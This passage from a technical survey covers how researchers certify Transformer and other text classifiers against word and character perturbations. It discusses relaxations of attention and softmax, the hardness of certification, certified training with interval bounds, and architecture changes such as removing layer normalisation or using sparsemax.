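
The constant and the single sum already have the required form, so only the double sum needs a relaxation. Its terms are small when the perturbation is small. The verifier computes a range for the double sum and represents that range by a new noise symbol. For the query and key above, the product is 2 + 0.1ε − 0.01ε². Since ε² lies between 0 and 1, the last term lies between −0.01 and 0, and the verifier bounds the score by [1.89, 2.10]. The true range is [1.89, 2.09]. Shi's planes gave [1.89, 2.13] and intervals gave [1.71, 2.31].

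An ordinary zonotope describes a box exactly but not an ℓ2 ball. In 256 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around such a ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Bonaert and colleagues therefore extended the definition to a multi-norm zonotope, in which a value has the form

c + a·φ + b·ε, with ‖φ‖ₚ ≤ 1 and every |εⱼ| ≤ 1.

The symbols in φ describe the original ball around the embedding, and those in ε describe the errors that later relaxations add. The largest possible value is c + ‖a‖_q + Σ|bⱼ|, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before.

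For softmax, DeepT uses a version of the formula that contains only differences between scores:

a₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − s₁)), summing over the other tokens j.

Wei, Wu and colleagues point out in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* that this form avoids a multiplication that Shi's method needs. It also removes much of the looseness. If s₁ lies in [1.71, 2.31] and one other token has a score of 1, even interval arithmetic now bounds the weight within [0.67, 0.79], compared with [0.43, 1.22] for the usual form of softmax.

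Using the fact that attention weights sum to one tightens the bounds further. In this example, the second token's weight lies between 0.21 and 0.33. If both tokens have a value of 10, the head's output is exactly 10, but bounding the two weights independently gives a range of 8.8 to 11.2. DeepT enforces the constraint explicitly, which Shi and colleagues did not do.

The drawback is that every relaxed operation adds at least one noise symbol. With four heads and 32 tokens, the scores of a single layer alone add 4,096. Albarghouthi notes that verifiers stay fast by occasionally eliminating some of them. For example, a verifier can replace 0.02ε₇ + 0.01ε₈ in a value with 0.03ε_new. The value's range stays the same, but the new term can't cancel against the ε₇ or ε₈ terms in other values.

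Published accounts of DeepT's results on text appear to conflict. Bonaert and colleagues report a 28-fold gain in certified radius, but Huang and colleagues describe DeepT as more efficient than Shi's backward propagation and no better in what it verifies. They are probably comparing DeepT with different baselines. Shi's mixed method matched full backward propagation on small models with few layers, but it may fall behind on deeper ones, where full backward propagation is very slow.

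### Linearising softmax only once

Both Shi's method and DeepT replace each exponential by a straight line, then replace the reciprocal by another, and combine the two. Wei and colleagues keep the intermediate bounds curved. Their exponential-reciprocal bounds use the exponential itself as its own lower bound, since it is already convex, and treat the reciprocal in the same way. Their log-sum-exp bounds start from the logarithm of the attention weight, which equals

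−log(1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − s₁)).

This function is concave, so it can serve as its own upper bound. The method then applies one more exponential to turn the logarithm back into a weight, and bounds that exponential from above by the line through its end points.

For two tokens whose scores differ by an amount between −2 and 2, the formulas give these bounds at the midpoint, where the true weight is 0.5:

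| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant over the whole range | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Straight lines at every step | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The linear upper bound is worse here than the constant one. Wei and colleagues also found it worse in simulations, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

Bound propagation can only pass on linear functions, so Wei and colleagues, as a last step, replace the curved bound with a tangent plane. Softmax is then linearised once instead of several times. In their tests, the gains from these tangent planes were much larger on images than on text. On a medium-sized attention network for MNIST (handwritten digits), the certified share of 500 images rose from 30.0% to 71.6% when each pixel could change by 5/256. On a Transformer for SST-2, the two-class version of the SST sentiment data, the certified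 share rose from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest radius they tried. The gain on text was at most 2.2 percentage points across the eight radii, and there was no gain at the two smallest.

### Choosing planes for the prediction at hand

Verifiers can also adjust their relaxations to each prediction. CROWN chooses the slope of each lower bound on ReLU by a fixed rule. Its successor, alpha-CROWN, optimises these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final lower bound on the margin. The bound is sound at every step, so the search can stop at any time.

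Huang and colleagues apply the idea to the products in attention. Let U₁ be the upper plane that Shi's verifier uses for a product and U₂ the equally good alternative. Any mixture

(1 − t)U₁ + tU₂, with t between 0 and 1,

is also a valid upper bound, and it has the same average gap to the true product. The average therefore gives no reason to prefer one mixture to another. What counts is the gap at the input with the smallest margin, which depends on the text and on the rest of the network. In the query-key example, the mixture's maximum is 2.13 − 0.04t, so the search should move towards t = 1, where the bound is exact.

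They tested this on text only, with the same kind of models and the same data as Shi and colleagues. One embedding could move. These are the average certified radii in the ℓ2 norm:

| Data and layers | Fixed planes | Optimised mixtures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 5% |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 5% |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 9% |
| SST, 1 | 0.466 | 0.468 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 | 0.329 | 0.336 | 2% |
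| SST, 3 | 0.271 | 0.279 | 3% |

The improvement is consistent but small. On three-layer Yelp models, the mixtures gave the largest radius for 58 of 60 combinations of sentence and position. Checking one radius took up to 100 seconds instead of 21, and the search for the largest radius needs about 15 checks. Huang and colleagues also tried planes tangent to a curved bound on the product. On one-layer SST models, these gave a radius of 0.431, smaller than with the fixed planes. Optimising the planes also narrowed the ranges inside the network, by more in later layers, which suggests that deeper models could benefit more.

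In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao reach a similar construction from another direction. At each point, the tighter upper bound is the smaller of the two planes, and one can write it with a ReLU:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Verifiers' existing methods for ReLU then also apply to attention products. Replacing this ReLU with a line of slope t gives U₁ − t(U₁ − U₂), the same mixture as before. One version of the verifier picks the plane by a rule, and another optimises it.

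### The exact optimum over a box of scores

Suppose a verifier has computed a separate interval for each attention score. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to find the exact worst case of softmax over all these intervals at once. The verifier needs the smallest value of

(Σ cⱼ exp(sⱼ)) / (Σ exp(sⱼ)),

where cⱼ measures how much attention to token j adds to the margin. If all scores but one stay fixed, this ratio either always rises or always falls with the remaining score. The minimum therefore has every score at one end of its interval. For 32 tokens that still leaves about 4.3 billion combinations, but sorting the tokens by cⱼ reduces them to 33. In the worst case, some number of tokens with the smallest cⱼ have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest.

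If three tokens have c = 0, 1 and 3 and scores between 0 and 1, the attention-weighted average of c is 1.33 when every score is 0. Raising the scores to 1 one at a time, in order of increasing c, changes the average to 0.85, 0.89 and then 1.33, so the minimum is 0.85. Bounding each attention weight separately gives a lower bound of only 0.62, and also requiring the weights to sum to one raises it to 0.73.

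Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested their method on images rather than text, dividing MNIST pictures into patches and treating the patches as tokens. When the task was to tell zeros from ones, with 16 patches and a pixel change of 0.03, their method certified 77.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits and the same pixel change, the figures were 1.2% and 0.1%. For complete blocks with attention and a feed-forward part, trained on pictures of clothing, certified accuracy at a pixel change of 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%.

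They also compared the sorting method with alpha-CROWN and with branch and bound, which splits the perturbation set into parts and bounds each separately. Splitting narrows the ranges, which tightens the relaxations, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. On selected small attention blocks, branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds per trial, alpha-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds and the sorting method took less than 0.1 seconds. The sorting method was competitive with alpha-CROWN throughout and better at larger perturbations and in higher dimensions.

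No method that uses only the score intervals and the coefficients cⱼ can give a tighter bound. Such a method still lets a token's score and value vary independently, although both depend on the same vector. Suppose a head attends to a fixed token with score 0 and value 0, and to a varying token with score t and value 1 − t, where t lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The highest true output is 0.523, at t = −0.1. Combining the highest score, 0.1, with the highest value, 1.1, gives a bound of 0.577. The error of about 0.055 is larger than the output's true range of 0.050. If t may vary only a tenth as much, the error and the range both shrink by about a factor of ten, so the bound remains just as loose relative to the range.

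### Why one attention head can be NP-hard

Ataei studies a single attention head with fixed weights, where each input token vector may vary within its own set. The task is to find the largest value that the head's output can take along a fixed direction. This value could be, for example, the head's contribution to a margin.

The difficulty does not come from softmax, because over a box of scores the sorting method finds the exact answer in little more time than it takes to read the scores. Ataei also proves that the total change in the attention weights is at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score changes, however many tokens there are.

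The score is the hard part to bound when the query and a key can both vary. It can be written as u·Qu′, where u describes the change to the query's token, u′ describes the change to the key's token, and every coordinate of both lies between −1 and 1. With u′ fixed, the score is linear in u, so it can be maximised with every coordinate of u at −1 or 1. The same holds for u′ with u fixed. Finding the largest score therefore means choosing a sign for every coordinate of u and u′.

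This is closely related to the maximum cut problem, which also assigns one of two labels to each point of a network, so that as many links as possible join points with different labels. Ataei builds a matrix Q from the links such that the largest score equals four times the maximum cut. If the values are fixed, the head's output rises with the score, so a method that always found the worst case of such a head would also solve maximum cut, which is NP-hard. The argument needs only two tokens, one of which is the query.

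Approximation does not help in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can bound the worst case to within 1/200 of the output range for every head of this kind whose score can move over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. The output range is the distance between the lowest and highest outputs that the perturbation set allows. For example, moving a score from −1 to 1 against a fixed score of 0 changes the attention weight from 0.27 to 0.73.

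This theorem concerns the hardest heads, and trained heads may be easier. It also depends on the tokens varying within boxes. If two tokens instead vary in balls centred on zero and the values are fixed, a standard matrix calculation gives the largest score. Ataei leaves open the complexity for balls with more keys or varying values.

With a fixed query, the exact worst case is computable in polynomial time. Let hⱼ be the value of token j along the chosen direction. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

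Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

Each term depends on only one token, so one can maximise the terms separately and add the results. Repeatedly halving the interval of possible λ then finds the value at which this total is zero, and that value of λ is the worst case.

The same method handles lists of permitted words. If the query word may also change, it solves one fixed-query problem for each candidate query. For a 20-word text with five alternatives per word, it needs only about 700 candidate scores per head. This does not solve the synonym problem for a classifier, because the lists describe only the inputs of the first attention layer. From the second block onwards, each token's vector also depends on all the other words.

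### Adding up worst cases that cannot occur together

CROWN, alpha-CROWN and related methods bound one operation at a time and then combine the bounds. Suppose a margin contains x² + y², where the point (x, y) lies within distance 1 of the origin. The true maximum of this sum is 1. A linear upper bound on x² has to be at least 1 at x = −1 and at x = 1, so it is also at least 1 at x = 0. The same holds for y², so the combined bound is at least 2, even though x² and y² cannot both equal 1 at any allowed point. With 768 squares instead of two, the bound would be at least 768 and the true maximum would still be 1.

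No choice of slope avoids this loss, so alpha-CROWN cannot remove it by optimising the slopes. Layer normalisation involves this kind of calculation because it computes a variance. In GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, bounding the squares separately overestimates the second-order part of the variance (the part that grows with the square of the perturbation) by a factor of 767.

Ataei gives a general formula for the case where every operation has one input and constant upward curvature. If H is the matrix that collects these curvatures, the exact second-order maximum over a ball of radius ρ is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of H. Bounding each operation separately gives at least ½ρ² times the sum of all the eigenvalues. The two values are equal only if the curvature lies in a single direction.

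The effect is large in a trained model. Ataei perturbed one input token of a GPT-2 block and examined how far the block's output departs from its linear approximation. The analysis predicted that methods bounding one operation at a time would overestimate this departure by a median factor of 140 (range 33 to 722 over 132 cases). At the smaller radii, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum of separate worst cases. Curvature spread over many directions accounts for a factor of about 11 in the median overestimate. Most of the rest arises because positive and negative terms do not cancel when each is bounded separately.

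Softmax again contributed little. With softmax counted as one operation, the activation function in the feed-forward layer and the products of attention weights and values together accounted for 79% to 92% of the total. If text classifiers behave similarly, this may help explain why better softmax bounds gained so little on SST-2.

### Certificates for the heads of GPT-2 small

Ataei's own certificate treats all the products in a head together. It introduces a variable for each product of two varying quantities and arranges these variables in a matrix. For a real input, this matrix is positive semidefinite (none of its eigenvalues is negative) and has rank one. The certificate keeps the first condition and drops the second, because only the first leads to a convex problem that solvers can handle efficiently. For the exponential in softmax, an exponential cone constraint represents the lower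 side exactly, and a straight line bounds the upper side.

Halving the perturbation radius roughly halves how far the output can move, but it cuts the proven limit on this certificate's error to a quarter. The bound therefore becomes nearly exact for very small perturbations. In the experiments, the errors of CROWN and alpha-CROWN shrank at about the same rate but with a larger constant factor, though nobody has proved this rate for them.

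The tests covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. Every token vector that a head reads, including the query's, could move within a ball whose radius was a given percentage of the vector's length. The table shows the median error at query position 4 (the fifth token), divided by the distance over which the output can move, so a value of 1 means that the bound exceeds the worst case by that whole distance. For CROWN, alpha-CROWN and the conic certificate, the worst case is the worst one found by a search, because the exact one is unknown when the query varies.

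| Radius | IBP | CROWN | alpha-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

CROWN's error is 8 to 22 times that of the conic certificate, and alpha-CROWN's is 7 to 18 times. With a fixed query, where the exact worst case is available, both ratios are about 4 to 5. The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 cases. Running alpha-CROWN for up to 500 optimisation steps changed its median ratio by less than 0.1%, as expected from the argument about separate worst cases.

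The favourable regime covers only very small radii. Attention scores in GPT-2 are so sensitive that it ends at about 0.4% of a vector's length, and replacing one word with another almost certainly moves its vector much further. At a radius of 1%, with longer contexts included, only 37% of the conic certificates were within 10% of the output's movement, and at 2% only 24% were. Branch and bound helps if there is time for it. On one prompt at a radius of 1%, splitting the score ranges and solving 24 problems per head cut the median error from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's movement.

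CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head. The conic certificate takes a median of 22 seconds at query position 4, 115 at position 8 and 382 at position 12, including a correction for solver inaccuracy. At the median time for position 12, running it on all 144 heads would take about 15 hours for one prompt, one radius and one output direction per head.

Even then, the result would be 144 statements about individual heads, not a certificate for a prediction. Each statement assumes that the head's input vectors stay within the given balls. Showing which changes to the text keep them there requires bounds through all the earlier blocks, and the head's output passes through all the later blocks before it affects a class score.

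### From one head to a whole model

Bounds that are tight for each layer can become loose when chained through a deep network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test in which a verifier passed zonotope-like sets through an artificial four-layer Transformer, one layer at a time. At a perturbation size of 0.005, it certified 12.5% of the queries at layer 2 and none at layer 3. At 0.01, it certified none at either layer. Replacing all the preceding layers with a single linear approximation plus an error term restored certification. But this method estimated the error from 30 sampled points, which can miss the largest error, so it is not sound without a proven bound on the error.

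Almost no verification work has covered complete pre-trained text models. Huang and colleagues did not test any, citing the limits of current techniques and of their graphics processors. The closest case is TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, which Liu, Zhang and Zhao included among ten sentiment models. They ran 140 verification tasks on each model, letting some word embeddings vary within balls, and report tighter results than Shi's method on most tasks, though with more computation. This is still some way from certifying an ordinary pre-trained classifier against rewording, because TinyBERT is much smaller than BERT and the tasks used balls around embeddings rather than lists of substitute words.

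Ataei suggests adapting the model as well as the verifier. The constant that limits the conic certificate's error is an explicit function of an attention head's weights and is differentiable almost everywhere, so training could penalise heads that are hard to certify.

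## Changing the training or the architecture so that a proof goes through

Researchers penalised loose bounds during training several years before Ataei suggested doing so for attention heads. Two networks can compute the same function but differ greatly in how easy they are to certify. Suppose two hidden values h₁ and h₂ always equal the same input x, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. One network outputs h₁ and another outputs 10h₁ − 9h₂. Both outputs equal x, but interval arithmetic bounds the first by [0.9, 1.1] and the second by [−0.9, 2.9]. If a positive output means "positive review", interval arithmetic can certify the first network's prediction but not the second's.

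Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so it doesn't favour networks whose robustness is easy to prove. One remedy is to include the robustness bound in the training objective. Another is to replace the parts of the architecture that are hardest to bound.

### Training on the worst case

The objective that Jia and colleagues minimise is a weighted sum over the training texts,

(1 − κ) · loss + κ · worst-case loss,

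where κ lies between 0 and 1. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the original text. The second is an upper bound on that loss over the whole perturbation set, which IBP supplies. With two classes, the loss at a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so a lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound on the loss. Take a review with a margin of 4.6 and a lower bound of −0.4. Its ordinary loss is 0.01 and its worst-case loss is 0.91. With κ = 0.5 the total is 0.46, nearly all of it from the bound, so training keeps adjusting the weights even though the prediction is already right. Gradient descent works as usual because the interval formulas are differentiable almost everywhere.

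Training on the full perturbation set from the start works less well. Jia and colleagues first shrink each input interval [l, u] towards the original word's coordinate φ and then widen it:

l_new = φ − ε(φ − l), u_new = φ + ε(u − φ),

with ε rising linearly from 0 to 1. If φ is 0.2 and the synonyms span [−0.4, 1.0], the interval at ε = 0.5 is [−0.1, 0.6]. They raise κ over the same period and then train for more epochs at full width. Skipping the widening cost their convolutional network five percentage points of certified accuracy. Holding κ fixed did no harm.

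The word vectors also affect whether a proof goes through. IBP encloses the vectors of a word's synonyms in the smallest possible axis-aligned box. Two synonyms at (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce a unit square, most of which is far from either word. Rotating the space by 45 degrees shrinks the box to a line segment. Jia and colleagues let the network learn a transformation of this kind by passing each fixed, pre-trained vector through a trainable layer before they compute the box. Without that layer, or with the box computed before it, they could not get the convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

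### What small networks gain and lose

IBP training raised the convolutional network's certified accuracy on IMDB to 74.2% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Jia and colleagues found similar gains with other models. They also used SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They allowed changes only to the second sentence.

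| Data and model | Certified, normal training | Certified, IBP training | Attacked, IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 0.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 2.3% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention between the sentences | 1.4% | 72.4% | 73.7% |

The last model is not a Transformer, but it computes softmax attention weights, so IBP training can work with a layer of that type. On SNLI, the ordinary accuracy of the model with summed vectors fell from about 83% to about 79%. An epoch of IBP training took two to four times as long as a normal one.

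The loss of accuracy does not look like overfitting. The IBP-trained convolutional network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower share than the normally trained network managed on the test set, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might. The IBP-trained network's robustness errors were mostly on reviews it had already been unsure about. Only 14% were on reviews it had originally classified with more than 70% confidence, compared with 92% for the normally trained network.

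Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained shallow convolutional networks against a limited number of synonym swaps or typos. The synonyms came from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and had to match the original word's part of speech. The typos replaced a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. An ordinary box around all the altered sentences would also contain sentences with more changes than the limit allows, even ones with every word replaced. They therefore used a simplex, a shape with one corner for the original text and one for each possible single change.

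Let x be the embeddings of the original sentence and dₘ the shift that the m-th change makes to them. With a limit of three changes, the simplex has corners at x and at every x + 3dₘ. Three changes in different places give x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃, which lies inside the simplex because it is the average of x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃. The method runs each corner through the first layer, records the range of each value and passes these ranges through the remaining layers as plain intervals.

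Each SST sentence could have up to three changes, and each AG News article up to two. The perturbation sets were small enough to enumerate, although one sentence had 1,436,026 variants. The last column below is therefore the exact share of texts that stay correctly classified under every permitted change, whether or not a bound could prove it.

| Data and change | Training | Unaltered texts | Under HotFlip | Under every permitted change |
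|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, typos | On HotFlip attacks | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, typos | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, synonyms | Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| SST, synonyms | On HotFlip attacks | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, synonyms | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, typos | Normal | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| AG News, typos | On HotFlip attacks | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
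| AG News, typos | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Training on attacks gave the best robustness to typos on SST when measured with HotFlip, but checking every allowed typo cut its score from 74.9% to 25.8%. HotFlip missed, for example, that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flips the prediction from negative to positive. The case for IBP is weaker with synonyms, where it gained only 1.9 points over training on attacks and lost 3.3 points on unaltered sentences.

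### Certified training of a Transformer

Huang and colleagues left self-attention to future work. In 2020, Xu and colleagues trained a Transformer for certification on SST-2, allowing up to six words per sentence to be replaced with synonyms from Jia and colleagues' lists. The model had one layer, four heads and a hidden size of 64, and it read at most 32 tokens. Over the first ten epochs, they gradually widened the perturbation set by moving each substitute's embedding from that of the original word to its own. They then trained for 15 more epochs.

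They compared two ways of computing the worst-case loss. The first used intervals throughout, while the second used intervals for the ranges inside the network and a single backward pass of linear bounds from the output. The second requires far less computation than the full linear method.

| Training | Unaltered sentences | Certified, 1 word replaced | Certified, 6 words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
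| Ordinary | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| Intervals | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Intervals and a backward pass | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| The same, for 1 replaced word, with a different schedule | 79.2% | 77.0% | 73.9% |

The first row uses the best bounds available for the ordinary model. The second and third rows are averages over five runs. Certified training doubled the certified share at six replacements and lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences by about 3.5 points. The backward pass added less than a point over intervals alone, so most of the benefit came from training on any bound, not from the tighter one.

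The interval result is the same for one replacement and six because a box at each position does not track how many words have changed, so in effect it covers replacing every word at once. The third row barely changes either, which suggests that swapping in words from the lists hardly affects the trained network's output. Only about one sentence in a hundred was correctly classified but not certified. In the last row, a model trained for a single replacement can keep slightly more of its ordinary accuracy, but it certifies fewer sentences at six.

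An LSTM trained the same way reached 76.6% certified accuracy at six replacements and 79.4% accuracy on unaltered sentences. Certified training gave the two architectures nearly equal results, although the ordinary LSTM had been practically impossible to certify.

More recent work on training against synonym lists has gone back to simpler networks. *S-GBT*, by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), covers LSTMs and convolutional networks. It extends growth bound matrices, the method of *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025). A growth bound matrix M limits the first derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, and Bouri and colleagues add a tensor T that limits the second derivatives. Training penalises the entries of both. If the input moves by δ, output i changes by at most

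Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

This formula gives a valid bound, but it is no tighter than the bound from M alone. M already limits the slope everywhere in the input region, so if the region contains the straight line between the two inputs, the first sum is enough and adding the second can only loosen the bound. Penalising curvature may still make a network more robust, but the evidence for that comes from testing networks against attacks.

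Bouri and colleagues report "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic. That figure is the share of correctly classified questions that stayed correctly classified under one attack program, so it is an attacked accuracy, not a certified one. The network classified only 63.3% of unaltered questions correctly, compared with 72.6% after standard training. Its accuracy under that attack was therefore about 57% of all questions (90.7% of 63.3%).

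### Layer normalisation without the division

Xu and colleagues' Transformer also used the simplified layer normalisation of Shi and colleagues, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. To bound the standard deviation, the verifier must bound the square of each coordinate's difference from the mean. If that difference can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5, the linear lower bound on its square is 0. When many of these ranges cross zero, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small and the upper bound on the quotient very large. A small constant added to the variance keeps the quotient finite, but with a typical value of 10⁻⁵, the division could still multiply a coordinate by as much as 316.

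Shi and colleagues compared models with and without the division, letting one embedding move in the ℓ2 norm:

| Data and layers | Normalisation | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Distance to nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 |
| Yelp, 1 | No division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 |
| Yelp, 2 | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 |
| Yelp, 2 | No division | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 |
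| SST, 1 | Standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 |
| SST, 1 | No division | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.7 |
| SST, 2 | Standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.6 |
| SST, 2 | No division | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.6 |

Removing the division from layer normalisation increased the certified radius by a factor of between 25 and about 100 and changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Models without layer normalisation had similar radii and accuracies, so the division seems to be what prevents the verifier from certifying larger radii.

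The last column shows that the nearest word that changes the prediction is about 15 to 25 times closer in the modified models. They are not necessarily more fragile, because each model learns its own embeddings and the modified ones may place all words closer together. But a larger radius does not prove greater robustness to actual word substitutions either. The proof has become much tighter relative to the model's own scale. On one-layer Yelp models, the radius rose from about 0.1% to 48% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction.

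A larger language model can also do without normalisation. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 layer normalisations from a trained model of GPT-2's size. Over 5,000 further training steps, the loss on web text rose by only 0.0087, or about 1% in perplexity. Training a model from the start with a more easily verified replacement gave a loss at least 0.18 above that of the standard model.

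### Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Another way to certify a network is to limit how sharply its output can change with its input. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant G, moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most Gr. A text with a margin of 4.6 therefore has a certified radius of 4.6/G, which takes one run of the network and one division to compute. For a stack of layers, the product of the layers' constants is a valid constant for the whole stack.

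Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that ordinary dot-product attention has no such constant when its inputs are unbounded. A one-dimensional example shows the reason. Let three tokens be x, t and −t, and let every query, key and value equal its token. At x = 0, all scores for the first token are 0 and each attention weight is one third. Raising x by a small amount h raises the score with t by ht and lowers the score with −t by the same amount. The weight on t rises by about ht/3 and the weight on −t falls by as much. Each shift adds ht²/3 to the output, and x's own value adds h/3, so the slope is

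(1 + 2t²)/3.

The slope is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. A tiny change in the query changes the output more when the other tokens are further apart, and no single number bounds the slope for all t.

L2 attention replaces the dot product of query and key with the negative of their squared distance, so tokens far from the query receive almost no weight. In the same example, the slope is 1.4 for t = 1, almost exactly 1 for t = 10 and below 1.65 for every t. The example uses the same map for queries and keys, which the general guarantee also requires. A pre-trained model cannot simply switch to this formula, because its weights were fitted to dot products.

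Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, and layer normalisation keeps the inputs to attention bounded. But layer normalisation is very steep near vectors whose coordinates are all equal. With a smoothing constant of 10⁻⁵ and a gain of 1, its slope there reaches 316, and the product of the constants of many layers would contain that factor repeatedly.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can give a bound too large to be useful, even when each constant is small. Each half of a block adds its result to its input. If the added part has a constant of 1, the sum may have a constant of 2, and the 24 halves of a 12-block model give 2²⁴, about 17 million. The certified radius for a margin of 4.6 would then be below one millionth. Averaging the input and the added part keeps the constant at 1, as long as every layer's constant is held at 1. This constraint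 restricts what the classifier can learn. For example, if the margin's constant is 1, replacing "perfect" with "terrible" can move the margin from 4.6 to −4.6 only if the two embeddings are at least 9.2 apart.

### Sparsemax and exact verification

Sparsemax is an alternative to softmax that assigns a weight of exactly zero to tokens with low scores. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score, sets negative results to zero and chooses τ so that the weights sum to one:

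aⱼ = max(sⱼ − τ, 0), Σⱼ aⱼ = 1.

For the scores 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 from the review in the opening section, τ is 1 and "perfect" receives all the attention. If its score drops to 1.5, τ becomes 0.75 and the first two weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

Once it is known which tokens have positive weights, everything in this formula is linear. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can therefore represent sparsemax without any relaxation. It gives each token a variable zⱼ that is either 0 or 1 and imposes

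aⱼ ≥ sⱼ − τ, aⱼ ≤ sⱼ − τ + B(1 − zⱼ), 0 ≤ aⱼ ≤ zⱼ,

where B is a large constant. With zⱼ = 1 the weight must equal sⱼ − τ, and with zⱼ = 0 it must be zero. According to Ataei, mixed-integer programming finds the exact worst case for sparsemax attention. The price is a search that may have to consider exponentially many combinations of zeros and ones.

Replacing softmax does not make the whole attention layer piecewise linear because, as Somani points out, the layer still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. Ataei traced the hardness of certification to those products. The argument from the maximum cut problem needs only a weight that rises with the score, and a sparsemax weight does so while it is between 0 and 1. Sparsemax should therefore not make the hard cases easier to certify, although it removes one source of slack.

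Somani's GPT-2-sized model with sparsemax and a piecewise linear activation function had a loss of 3.197 on web text, compared with 3.134 for the standard version. Also removing normalisation raised the loss to 3.206, which is about 7% higher perplexity than the standard version. These figures are for predicting text, so the effect on a classifier could differ.

To avoid the products between queries and keys, Somani replaced selected attention heads with small programs that choose positions by fixed rules. Part of the resulting network provably picks the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The choice also provably stays the same when each coordinate of the last internal vector changes by up to 0.01. These changes are made after all the attention layers, so the robustness proof doesn't cover rewording the prompt.

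### A Lipschitz certificate for edit distance

Synonym lists and embedding balls keep the length of the text fixed. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) certify classifiers against inserted, deleted and replaced characters. Levenshtein distance is the edit distance from the opening section, here counted in characters. Their certificate is deterministic, unlike CERT-ED's, and needs a single run of the network.

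The main difficulty is that edit distance applies to sequences of symbols, while the inner layers of a network handle sequences of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance there. It aligns two sequences as cheaply as possible, charging the distance between two vectors for a match and a vector's length for leaving it unmatched. They then find how much each layer can stretch this distance:

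- The embedding layer turns one edit into a distance of at most M(E), the largest length of any character's embedding or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- A convolutional layer passes each vector to q neighbouring positions through q matrices. It stretches the distance by at most the sum of their norms, M(K).
- The network adds up the vectors at all positions, and the difference between two classes' output weights, w_y − w_c, turns that sum into a margin.

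Multiplying these factors gives

G = ‖w_y − w_c‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(K_l) · M(E),

and the certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down to a whole number of edits. If G is 1, a margin of 2.3 certifies two edits. With several classes, the smallest such radius counts. Training the network so that its Lipschitz constant is 1 keeps the radii from collapsing.

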